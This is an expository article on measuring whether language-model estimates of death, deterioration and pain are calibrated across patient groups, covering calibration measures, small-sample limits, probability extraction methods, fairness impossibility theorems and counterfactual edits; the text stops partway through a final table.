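# Calibration of Language-Model Prognostic Estimates Across Patient Groups

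## What calibration means for a survival, deterioration or pain estimate

A prognostic estimate is a forecast about a single patient, such as the chance of dying within a year, the chance of needing intensive care by tomorrow, or the pain score the patient will report. Doctors have long taken these estimates from scoring charts and regression formulas, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce them from the text of a medical record. The estimates are calibrated if they match the outcomes, so that death occurs in about 20% of the patients estimated to have a 20% risk of it. They are calibrated within groups if they also match the outcomes in each group separately, such as women and men, or Black and white patients.

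Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of dying in hospital for two patients, one from group A and one from group B. The patient from A dies and the patient from B goes home. Both outcomes are consistent with a 20% risk, so the estimate can only be checked against outcomes for the other patients who received it. Suppose 1,800 of 9,000 such patients died in A, and 300 of 1,000 died in B. The estimate was right for A but too low for B, where 30% died. A ward that most closely monitored patients with estimates above 25% would have missed patients in B who needed that monitoring. Across both groups, 2,100 of 10,000 patients died, or 21%, which is close enough to 20% to hide the error for B.

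The comparison holds the predicted number fixed, so A and B may have quite different death rates overall without either estimate being wrong. (Calibration in each group is one standard of fairness among several, and it can conflict with others, such as equal error rates.)

### The outcome behind each number

A survival estimate is meaningful only if it specifies an event and a time frame. In a typical prompt from *CLSGen* (2026), which describes a way to train a model to give a probability with an explanation, the model reads a clinical document and must state, as an integer from 0 to 100, the probability that the patient will die outside hospital within a set number of days. Other studies use death before discharge, so they would count a patient who goes home on Friday and dies on Sunday as a survivor, while the *CLSGen* definition would count the same patient as a death.

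Some patients' follow-up also ends before the date the estimate refers to, which statisticians call censoring. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to write out a three-year survival probability by imitating a larger one. The researchers could leave out a training text if it gave more than 50% survival to someone whose event came before three years, or less than 50% to someone known to be alive at that point. They could not apply this check to a patient whose follow-up ended after 18 months without an event. The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* warns that censored data need more advanced methods than directly comparing predictions with outcomes.

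Deterioration is usually defined as any of several events within a short period, such as transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) examines a British model for adults admitted with covid-19. The model defines deterioration as any need for ventilatory support or critical care, or death, and about 43% of patients met that definition. Removing one of these items from the definition would make the same predictions too high. Ventilatory support and critical care also depend on staff decisions, not only on the patient's health.

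Unlike survival and deterioration, pain is usually predicted as a score from 0 to 10 rather than as a probability, and the prediction is compared with the patient's own score. Calibration then means, for example, that patients with a predicted score of 6 report 6 on average. A researcher can also ask for the probability of severe pain, defined for instance as a score of 7 or above. The calibration measures for survival and deterioration then apply, but the result depends on the chosen threshold.

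### The measures

Write $y_i = 1$ if patient $i$ had the outcome and $y_i = 0$ if not, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability. The observed-to-expected ratio for a group $g$ is

$$\text{O/E}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} y_i}{\sum_{i \in g} p_i}$$

An O/E ratio above 1 means the model underestimated risk, and a ratio below 1 means it overestimated risk. Group B in the opening example had 300 deaths against an expected 200, so its O/E is 1.5. The review *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* treats the ratio as a summary of overall calibration, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a model could give 40% to patients who die 20% of the time and 10% to an equal number who die 30% of the time. Its O/E would be exactly 1, even though every prediction was wrong and the model ranked the lower-risk patients as higher risk.

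The calibration curve catches this. It plots the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one, and a well-calibrated model stays near the diagonal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, place the curve third in a hierarchy of four increasingly strict tests. Agreement on the average comes at the bottom. Next comes a test of whether the predictions are too spread out or too timid, using the calibration slope $\beta$ from a regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

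$$\log\frac{P(y_i=1)}{1-P(y_i=1)} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues cite a heart-disease model whose slope fell to 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. With that slope and $\alpha = 0$, the observed rate would be 80% among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, and 20% among those with a predicted risk of 10%. The calibration intercept is the value of $\alpha$ when the analyst fixes $\beta$ at 1. Like O/E, it measures overall error, and a negative value means the predictions are too high on average.

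Strong calibration, the highest level in the hierarchy, requires the prediction to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. Calibration within groups falls between calibration across all patients and strong calibration, because a model can be right for women and for Black patients but still wrong for Black women over 80.

Machine-learning papers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps by the number of patients $n_b$ in each bin:

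$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

Many papers instead define expected calibration error (ECE) in terms of confidence and accuracy, so a 20% risk of death becomes 80% confidence in survival. This version can hide a one-sided error. For example, suppose a model gives half the patients a 20% risk and 10% of them die, and gives the other half an 80% risk and 70% of them die. The predicted risk is too high in both halves, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 0.8. But confidence is 80% for every patient, and accuracy is 90% in one half and 70% in the other, which averages to 80%, so the ECE is zero. Of the two versions, only the one based on death rates is suitable for checking whether a model understates risk in one group. It still drops the sign of the error, so a group whose predicted risk is too high and a group whose predicted risk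 is too low can have the same ECE.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Papers often list the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, as a calibration measure. Lower scores are better, but the score combines calibration with how well a model tells patients apart. Suppose a fraction $p$ of patients die and a model outputs $p$ for each of them. The patients who die each contribute $(1-p)^2$ and the survivors each contribute $p^2$, so the score is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. This model is calibrated on average but cannot tell patients apart. Its score depends only on the death rate, and is 0.0475 in a group where 5% die and 0.16 in a group where 20% die. A lower Brier score in one group may therefore mean only that a smaller share of its members died.

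AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, halving every prediction leaves it unchanged but doubles O/E. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients, in which the formulas ranked patients almost equally well (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776). The formula with the slightly higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other formula, which was well calibrated.

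Language models show the same split. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients from the Boston hospital database MIMIC-III and asked it ten times per patient whether the patient would die in hospital. Using the share of "death" answers as the risk gave a respectable AUROC of 0.76 but a Brier score of 0.211. Answering 13.2% for every patient, which is about the death rate in the dataset, would have scored better, at about 0.115. The smaller Qwen3-14B, from Alibaba, had an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.519, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

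The equivalent measures for pain scores are simpler. The average of reported minus predicted pain corresponds to O/E, a slope shows whether the predictions are too spread out, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, measures overall fit.

### How little a small group can tell

All of these are estimates from a finite number of patients, and the number that counts is the number of outcomes. If each of $N$ patients dies with probability $p$, the count of deaths $O$ has variance $Np(1-p)$. Treating the expected total as fixed, the standard error of the logarithm of O/E is approximately

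$$\text{SE}\big(\log \text{O/E}\big) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{O}}$$

and a 95% interval runs from O/E divided by $e^{1.96\,\text{SE}}$ to O/E multiplied by it. With a death rate of 14.5% the formula gives:

| Deaths in the group | Patients needed | Standard error | 95% interval if O/E is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 150 | 0.197 | 0.68 to 1.47 |
| 100 | about 690 | 0.092 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 200 | about 1,380 | 0.065 | 0.88 to 1.14 |
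| 2,000 | about 13,800 | 0.021 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

With 22 deaths, a model that understates the group's risk by a quarter (O/E of 1.33) can't be reliably distinguished from a perfectly calibrated one. Comparing the group with a much larger one doesn't help, because the standard error of the difference in log O/E between a group with 22 deaths and a group with 2,000 is 0.198, practically the same as for the small group alone. So a finding of "no significant difference" between a large group and a small one often carries very little information and shouldn't count as evidence that the model is equally well calibrated for both.

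Calibration curves and slopes need even more data. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of the covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 outcomes, in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30% among patients with a predicted risk under 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. A rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without to estimate a slope, and at least 200 of each for a curve. Riley and colleagues think this is too crude, since precision also depends on how the predictions are spread. Simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* support their view. The 95% interval for the slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200, while the interval for AUROC was only 0.09 wide with 100 events. A study can therefore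 have enough patients in a group to estimate AUROC fairly precisely but too few to estimate calibration well.

Pain models also need large validation samples. Riley and colleagues discuss a model that predicts chronic low back pain on a scale of 0 to 100. Its developers had 53 people in their validation data and found an $R^2$ of 0.40, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Riley and colleagues calculate that a proper check would need 184 people for the average error, 258 for the slope and 886 for $R^2$. Checking the model separately by race or sex would take more.

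### From a record to a number

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities are not explicit estimates of the risk of death, so researchers extract a risk in four main ways.

The most common way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to write one, called a verbalized probability, as in the *CLSGen* prompt. This works with any chatbot, takes a single response, and is zero-shot, meaning that it doesn't require training the model on solved cases.

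The token probability requires access to the model's internal scores, which commercial services do not always give. The prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and the researcher reads off the scores $\ell$ of the two possible answers before the model picks one:

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

Token probabilities distinguish more finely between patients than verbalized estimates do. On the same MIMIC-III patients, Jang and colleagues counted 1,375 distinct token probabilities from gpt-oss-120b but only 55 distinct verbalized values. This gradation was lost when they let the model reason before answering, because it then gave its chosen outcome a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. The cause seems to be that 71.7% of the written rationales ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer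 token then repeated. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the model still writes a number, such as "95", but the estimate is an expected value computed from the probabilities of all the digits that could have appeared in place of the 9 and the 5.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of answers that predict death as the estimated risk. With ten answers, that estimate can only be a multiple of 10%. Jang and colleagues found that this method needed around 30 responses per patient to outperform the verbalized number on a measure of how well each picked out the patients who died. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of responses.

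The remaining way is training. Developers can add an output layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability and fit it to thousands of records with known outcomes, or they can train the probability the model gives the answer token. Jang and colleagues trained the answer token. Their system writes out the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately, without a verdict, and then produces the answer token from which they read the risk. Across five hospital datasets, its ECE was on average 82.8% lower than that of the best rival language-model method. That figure averages over all patients, so it doesn't show how the remaining error was distributed across groups.

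The same model can give different risks for the same record depending on the method used to get the estimate, so a calibration result applies to a model and method together. Evidence that a model's token probabilities are fair to two groups would be only weak evidence that the number a doctor gets by typing the question into a chat window is also fair to them.

### Round numbers and probability words

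Most people would use these systems by typing a question, and several studies from 2026 examine the answers. The clearest finding is that models reuse a handful of round numbers. In the MIMIC-III test, with reasoning switched off, a single value made up 37.0% of gpt-oss-120b's verbalized risks and seven values made up 75.3%. For Qwen3-14B, seven values made up 86.5%.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same clustering in six models that answered quiz and arithmetic questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available integers. The most frequent values were also too high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was correct in 79% of those; OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was correct in 85% of the cases where it gave 95. A scale from 0 to 20 separated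 right answers from wrong ones slightly better than 0 to 100 did. The clustering evidently carries over to prognosis, but the overconfidence may not, because confidence in a quiz answer isn't a patient's risk of death.

Clustering can make estimates miscalibrated within groups even if the model ignores group membership. Suppose a model outputs 20% for everyone whose true risk is between 15% and 25%, and true risk among these patients averages 18% in group A and 22% in group B because B is sicker. The 20% estimate then overstates risk in A (O/E of 0.9) and understates it in B (O/E of 1.1). This error comes from the coarse scale rather than from prejudice in the training data, so a finer scale would remove it.

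The wording of the prompt also affects how spread out the estimates are. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked three models for the probability of everyday statements about a scene. When the models were asked directly, between 25% and 42% of their answers were either at most 5% or at least 95%. That share fell to between 4% and 14% when the prompt requested five estimates with weights and Jhang took the weighted average. In the two smaller models, this method also made the answers move less in response to new evidence, by about 43% and 68%. The statements had no true probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which answers were better calibrated.

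Chatbots often write "unlikely" or "possible" instead of giving a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models assigned to eleven such expressions with averages from 20 older studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions correctly but tended to assign them higher numbers than people do, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for humans. If a model uses words the way it rates them, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will take the risk to be smaller than the model's own figure. The study also had models convert a number to a word and then back to a number. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point error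 from answering 50 every time.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how models turn numbers into words and found a bias in the opposite direction. They gave nine models simulated predictions, framed as the risk of cancer, a severe drug reaction, a flood and so on, and had each model pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". All nine tended to overstate the likelihood relative to expert definitions of the phrases, though GPT-5.4 did so only marginally. Most of the models were small and the prompts differ considerably between the two studies, so it is unclear whether patients given a word instead of a number will tend to hear too much risk or too little.

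Their title also uses "miscalibrated" in a special sense. The score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers and does not use patient outcomes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 on a second task, describing how uncertain the prediction was, where no model exceeded 0.40. Yet GPT-5.4 picked the same phrase in all ten repetitions of every case, on both tasks. A doctor who repeats a question to a chatbot and gets the same answer learns that the answer is stable, but has no evidence from this that it is right.

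## Why groups with different death rates can be predicted equally well

A model that predicts a higher death rate in one group than in another may be wrong about that group, or the group may really have a higher death rate. Suppose a hospital's patients are either low-risk, with a 10% chance of dying, or high-risk, with a 40% chance, whatever group they belong to. Group A is 80% low-risk and group B is 50% low-risk. The base rate, the share of a group that dies, is then 16% in A (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%) and 25% in B (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40%).

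A model that gives every patient their true risk is calibrated in both groups. It also satisfies a weaker standard called sufficiency, under which patients with the same score die at the same rate whatever their group. A model can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated, for example if 30% of the patients it scores at 20% die in each group. The true-risk model's average prediction is 16% in A and 25% in B entirely because B has more high-risk patients.

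Now suppose the ward flags the high-risk patients for closer monitoring. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who died without a flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of survivors who had one. With 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients (flagged) | 200, of whom 80 die | 500, of whom 200 die |
| Low-risk patients (not flagged) | 800, of whom 80 die | 500, of whom 50 die |
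| False-negative rate | 80 of 160 = 50% | 50 of 250 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 120 of 840 = 14% | 300 of 750 = 40% |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 40% | 40% |

None of the predictions is wrong, but an auditor who saw only the error rates would see that the model misses half the deaths in A and a fifth of those in B, and would probably suspect bias against A. Other common measures also differ. AUROC is 0.68 in A and 0.70 in B, and the Brier score is 0.120 in A and 0.165 in B.

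### Two ways to break the model

Suppose the model now predicts a 30% risk of death for high-risk patients in B instead of 40%. The predictions for 1,000 B patients add up to 200 deaths and 250 die, so O/E in B is 1.25. The model underestimates deaths in B, but this may not be visible in the error rates. If the ward flags everyone above 25%, it flags the same patients as before, so neither error rate changes. AUROC within B also stays the same. If the ward flags everyone above 35%, it flags nobody in B, and the FNR rises from 20% to 100%.

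Or suppose the model gives every patient in B a 25% risk of death. O/E in B is exactly 1.00, although the prediction is 15 points too high for each low-risk patient and 15 points too low for each high-risk one. The calibration curve for B doesn't show these errors either, because its only point, at 25% predicted and 25% observed, lies on the diagonal. The errors do show up in AUROC, which falls to 0.5 within B, and in a comparison of predicted and observed deaths at each severity level.

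Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the same kind of averaging to argue that calibration is a weak guarantee. They imagine a bank that scores loan applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. A designer who left out income by mistake would get the same result. A language model that gave every patient in a group a typical figure for that group, and ignored the rest of the record, would have the same flaw.

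### The impossibility theorems

The unequal error rates in the example are not a peculiarity of its numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that a fair risk score might meet:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Patients who die have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who survive have the same average score in both groups.

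The accurate model meets only the first of the three conditions. Its average prediction for patients who die is 25% in group A and 34% in group B, and its average for survivors is 14% in A and 22% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short. Write $\pi$ for a group's base rate, $x$ for the average score of its survivors and $y$ for the average score of its patients who die. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to $\pi$, so

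$$(1-\pi)\,x + \pi\,y = \pi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-y)$$

If A and B share the same $x$ and $y$, then $\frac{16}{84}(1-y) = \frac{25}{75}(1-y)$. Because the two fractions differ, $y$ must be 1 and $x$ must be 0. This means that everyone who died had a score of 100% and everyone who survived had a score of 0%.

The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including a doctor's judgment. A score can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

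When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Suppose every patient in a group C has a true risk of 25%. C has the same base rate as B, but an accurate model gives patients who die an average predicted risk of 25% in C and 34% in B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for a yes-or-no flag. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. For any group,

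$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. In the example PPV is 40% in both groups, so the middle term is 1.5. The formula gives 0.190 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 14% for A and 0.333 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 40% for B, as in the table. If B had the same FNR as A, 50%, its false-positive rate would still be 25%. So if a flag has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ, except in the extreme case where every flagged patient dies.

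Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label had the same predictive value for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

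A calibrated score can still have a different PPV in each group. If the true risks of flagged patients ranged from 30% to 60%, and more of those in group B were near 60%, a larger share of flagged patients would die in B than in A, even with no error in the predictions.

### Error rates follow the mix of patients

Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the pattern to the distribution of risk within each group. If a hospital's predictions are accurate and its cut-off is fixed, that distribution determines both error rates. Whether the hospital applies the same standard to everyone depends on what happens at the cut-off, but error rates are averages over all patients on either side of it, including many far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

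Suppose the hospital starts admitting another 1,000 low-risk patients from group B. The false-positive rate in B falls from 40% to 18%, because the 300 false alarms are now divided by 1,650 survivors instead of 750. The false-negative rate rises from 20% to 43%, because 150 of the 350 deaths are now among patients without a flag. No existing patient's prediction or treatment has changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same effect in the courts. If police arrest more Black people for minor drug offences, more of the Black defendants are low-risk and their false-positive rate falls, even though the policy arguably harms Black people.

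Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) used a national survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. The diabetes rate was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false-positive rate would be 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. Doctors could instead screen 75% of each group by raising the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans, but this would leave some Asian Americans unscreened who were at higher risk than some white Americans who got the test.

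Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost every combination of smooth risk distributions, the screening rule that is best for each patient produces unequal false-positive rates. The proof assumes that there are enough tests for everyone and that the harms and benefits are the same for all patients. These assumptions are reasonable for a blood test but less so for intensive care, where giving one patient a bed may leave another without one.

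### The case for equal error rates

These errors still matter to the patients they affect. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to defendants labelled high-risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in their false-positive rates. In a hospital, a flag usually brings help, so the false-negative rate matters more. Of the patients who are going to die, 80% in B but only 50% in A get closer monitoring, even though nobody has misjudged the risk of the patients in A.

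*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the best-known argument for equal error rates, which it calls equalized odds. This standard rules out models that work well only for the majority, and a perfect predictor always meets it. The paper also argues that the standard improves incentives. If a hospital must equalize its error rates, the burden of poor prediction shifts from the disadvantaged group to the hospital, which can respond by collecting better data on the patients whose outcomes it predicts badly.

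The model that gives everyone in group B a 25% risk of death supports the case for auditing error rates. It passes the calibration check, but if the ward flags patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it flags no one in B, so the false negative rate there is 100%. An audit of error rates would have found this problem, which doesn't appear on the calibration curve.

Equalizing error rates can lead to worse decisions when the predictions are already accurate. Hardt and colleagues show how to equalize them after training by using different cut-offs for each group and, if necessary, flagging some patients at random. In the worked example, the ward could reach an FNR of 41% and a false-positive rate of 29% in both groups, but it would have to flag 141 patients in A whose risk is only 10% and leave 132 patients in B unflagged although their risk is 40%. About 53 of those 132 would die. A flag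 would also indicate a different risk in each group, since 28% of flagged patients would die in A and 40% in B.

Making predictions worse for one group can also equalize error rates. In data on violent reoffending, Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger pools and gave everyone in a pool its average risk. The false-positive rate for Black defendants matched the rate for white defendants only after their AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

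A difference in false negative rates is worth reporting because it shows who goes without monitoring, but it is poor evidence about whether a stated risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 20% in both groups.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

The worked example assumes that two patients with the same record have the same risk whatever their group. This assumption often fails in practice, and when it does, it matters whether the model has access to group membership. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences for the best possible predictor, which gives the true outcome frequency among all patients with the same inputs. Their results therefore describe differences between groups that would remain even with unlimited training data.

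The table shows four basic ways groups can differ, and real groups may differ in several of them at once. The last two columns describe the best predictor without access to group membership.

| Situation | Same in both groups | Differs between groups | Guaranteed calibration in each group? | Guaranteed equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk for a given record | Mix of records | Yes | No |
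| Outcome shift | Mix of records | Risk for a given record | No | No |
| Label shift | Records of those who die, and of those who survive | Base rate | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | Base rate | Records of those who die or survive | No | No |

In all four situations, the best predictor that uses group membership is calibrated in each group, but its error rates can still differ between groups.

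Covariate shift is the worked example. A model that knows a patient's severity gains nothing from knowing the group.

As an example of outcome shift, suppose half of each group has a mild record and half a severe one. Patients with mild records die 10% of the time in both groups, but those with severe records die 30% of the time in A and 50% in B. If the groups are the same size, the best model that doesn't use group membership predicts a 40% risk of death for every patient with a severe record. Its O/E is 0.8 in A and 1.2 in B.

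Label shift arises when the condition of interest produces the record, as an infection produces a fever. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of patients who will die and 20% of those who will survive, in both groups, and the base rates are again 16% in A and 25% in B. A ward that flags everyone with the sign has an FNR of 20% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it meets the standard of equal error rates. But patients with the sign have a 43% risk of death in A and a 57% risk in B, because a larger share of patients in A survive and can be falsely flagged. The best model without group membership assigns these patients a 51% risk in both groups, and its overall O/E is 0.83 in A and 1.15 in B. It therefore systematically overestimates risk in A and underestimates it in B, even though the error rates are equal.

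Under presentation shift, the same outcome looks different in the records of different groups. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and 20% of each dies. A warning sign appears in 80% of the A patients who will die but only 50% of the B patients who will, and in 20% of survivors in both groups. A patient without the sign then has a 6% risk of death in A and a 14% risk in B. A model that isn't told the patient's group estimates about 10% for both, so it understates the risk for B patients without the sign.

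Leaving group membership out of a model can cause errors, as in the diabetes example. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that when a model leaves out race, a cut-off set at a predicted risk of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. They also warn that race-specific estimates may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and they accept that the benefits of a race-blind model can outweigh its drawbacks.

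The choice is less clear for language models, because a medical record may reveal the patient's group even without the race or sex field. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the record identifies the group almost perfectly, the best predictors with and without group membership give nearly the same answers. In that case, deleting the field neither removes the group's influence nor causes the miscalibration described above.

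Equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. In each of the situations, the best predictor can perform better in some groups than in others on measures such as accuracy or AUROC, whether or not it uses group membership. A hospital could collect representative data, fit an excellent model and still find that it performs worse for one group. A miscalibrated model can also perform equally well across groups, as in the label-shift example.

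### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose an evaluation that adjusts for differences between groups. The analyst picks a variable $V$, such as severity, and reweights the whole patient population so that $V$ has the same distribution as in group $g$. Each patient gets a weight proportional to $P(g \mid V)$, the probability that a patient with that value of $V$ belongs to group $g$. The analyst then compares performance in the reweighted population with performance in group $g$.

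In the worked example, matching A means giving each low-risk patient a weight of 800/1,300 = 0.62 and each high-risk patient a weight of 200/700 = 0.29. The reweighted population has an FNR of 50%, the same as A. Matching B gives 20%, the same as B, so severity explains the whole difference in FNR. The result is different if the model gives high-risk B patients 30% and the ward flags patients above 35%. The population reweighted to match B then has an FNR of 77%, while B itself has 100%. The 23-point gap comes from the model's underestimate for B, not from severity.

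The right variable to adjust for depends on how the groups differ. Adjusting for the contents of the record explains performance gaps under covariate shift. Adjusting for the outcome explains them under label shift, if the model doesn't use group membership. Adjusting for the score itself tests sufficiency, and the best predictor that uses group membership always passes this test.

Simulation results generally matched these predictions. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on California census data, for which nobody knows the true causal structure. When they predicted whether people had public health insurance, the available personal details generally did not explain the gaps between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. When they predicted income above $50,000, the same kind of details explained more of the gaps, and adding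 group membership improved predictions less.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that a badly fitted model can pass the test. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for high-risk patients in both groups when their actual risk is 40%. It performs the same in A and B after matching on severity, but O/E is 1.33 in A and 1.67 in B because B has more high-risk patients. Comparing matched groups can miss this kind of error, so the analyst also has to compare predictions with patients' outcomes.

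### Separating a biased estimate from a base rate

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who finds that a model predicts different risks for two groups. It compares the average predictions, then the observed death rates, and then predicted and observed risk within each group at equal clinical severity. Applied to the accurate model and its two broken versions, it gives:

| | Accurate model | High-risk B patients given 30% | All B patients given 25% |
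|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, A and B | 16% and 25% | 16% and 20% | 16% and 25% |
| Observed death rate, A and B | 16% and 25% | 16% and 25% | 16% and 25% |
| O/E in B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Low-risk B patients, predicted and observed | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 25% and 10% |
| High-risk B patients, predicted and observed | 40% and 40% | 30% and 40% | 25% and 40% |

Average predictions alone don't show whether a model is equally accurate for both groups. The accurate model has a 9-point gap between groups, while the model that underestimates risk in B has a gap of only 4 points. A model that predicted 20.5% for everyone would have no gap, but it would overestimate risk in A (O/E of 0.78) and underestimate it in B (O/E of 1.22).

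Reporting the observed death rates as well shows whether the gap in predictions is the right size. This reveals the problem with the model that gives high-risk B patients 30%, because its predictions differ by 4 points between groups while the death rates differ by 9. The comparison does not reveal the problem with the model that gives everyone in B 25%.

For that the analyst has to divide patients by severity and draw a calibration curve for each group at each level. The severity measure should not be the model's own score, since that would put all the B patients with a 25% prediction back together. A bedside score calculated from vital signs and blood tests would do. (Checking calibration in many overlapping subgroups at once goes by the name of multicalibration.)

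If patients with the same severity score die equally often in both groups but the model predicts different risks for them, it is wrongly using group membership as a sign of risk. If their death rates differ and the predictions differ by the same amount, the predictions reflect a real difference in the data, which may exist because the severity score missed something about the patients or because the groups received unequal care. If their death rates differ but the model predicts the same risk for both groups, it underestimates the risk for one of them, even though an experiment that changed only the stated group would find no effect.

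The last step also needs the most data, because it splits each group's deaths by level of severity. If B has only 100 patients, about 20 high-risk patients die, which is too few to distinguish an O/E of 1.33 from perfect calibration.

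## Experiments that change only the patient's stated group

A researcher can test whether a model's estimates depend on a patient's stated race or sex by changing only that detail in the record, which is called a counterfactual edit. To test for race, the researcher removes any mention of it from a real patient's record, writes in "Black" or "white", and compares the model's estimates for the two versions. Both versions describe the same illness, so a difference between the estimates can't come from one group being sicker. The method needs no outcome data and can turn one record into a dozen test cases. Researchers have used it for predictions of death, length of stay and urgency, and for pain ratings.

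A counterfactual edit measures how sensitive the model's estimate is to the patient's stated group. The researcher has to know how often such patients die to tell whether the estimate before or after the edit is right.

### Sensitivity and error

Suppose that 12% of the men and 8% of the women with a certain record die. Four models each give an estimate for the male and the female version of that record:

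| Model | Male version | Female version | Effect of the edit | O/E, men | O/E, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex correctly | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores sex | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 0.80 | 1.60 |
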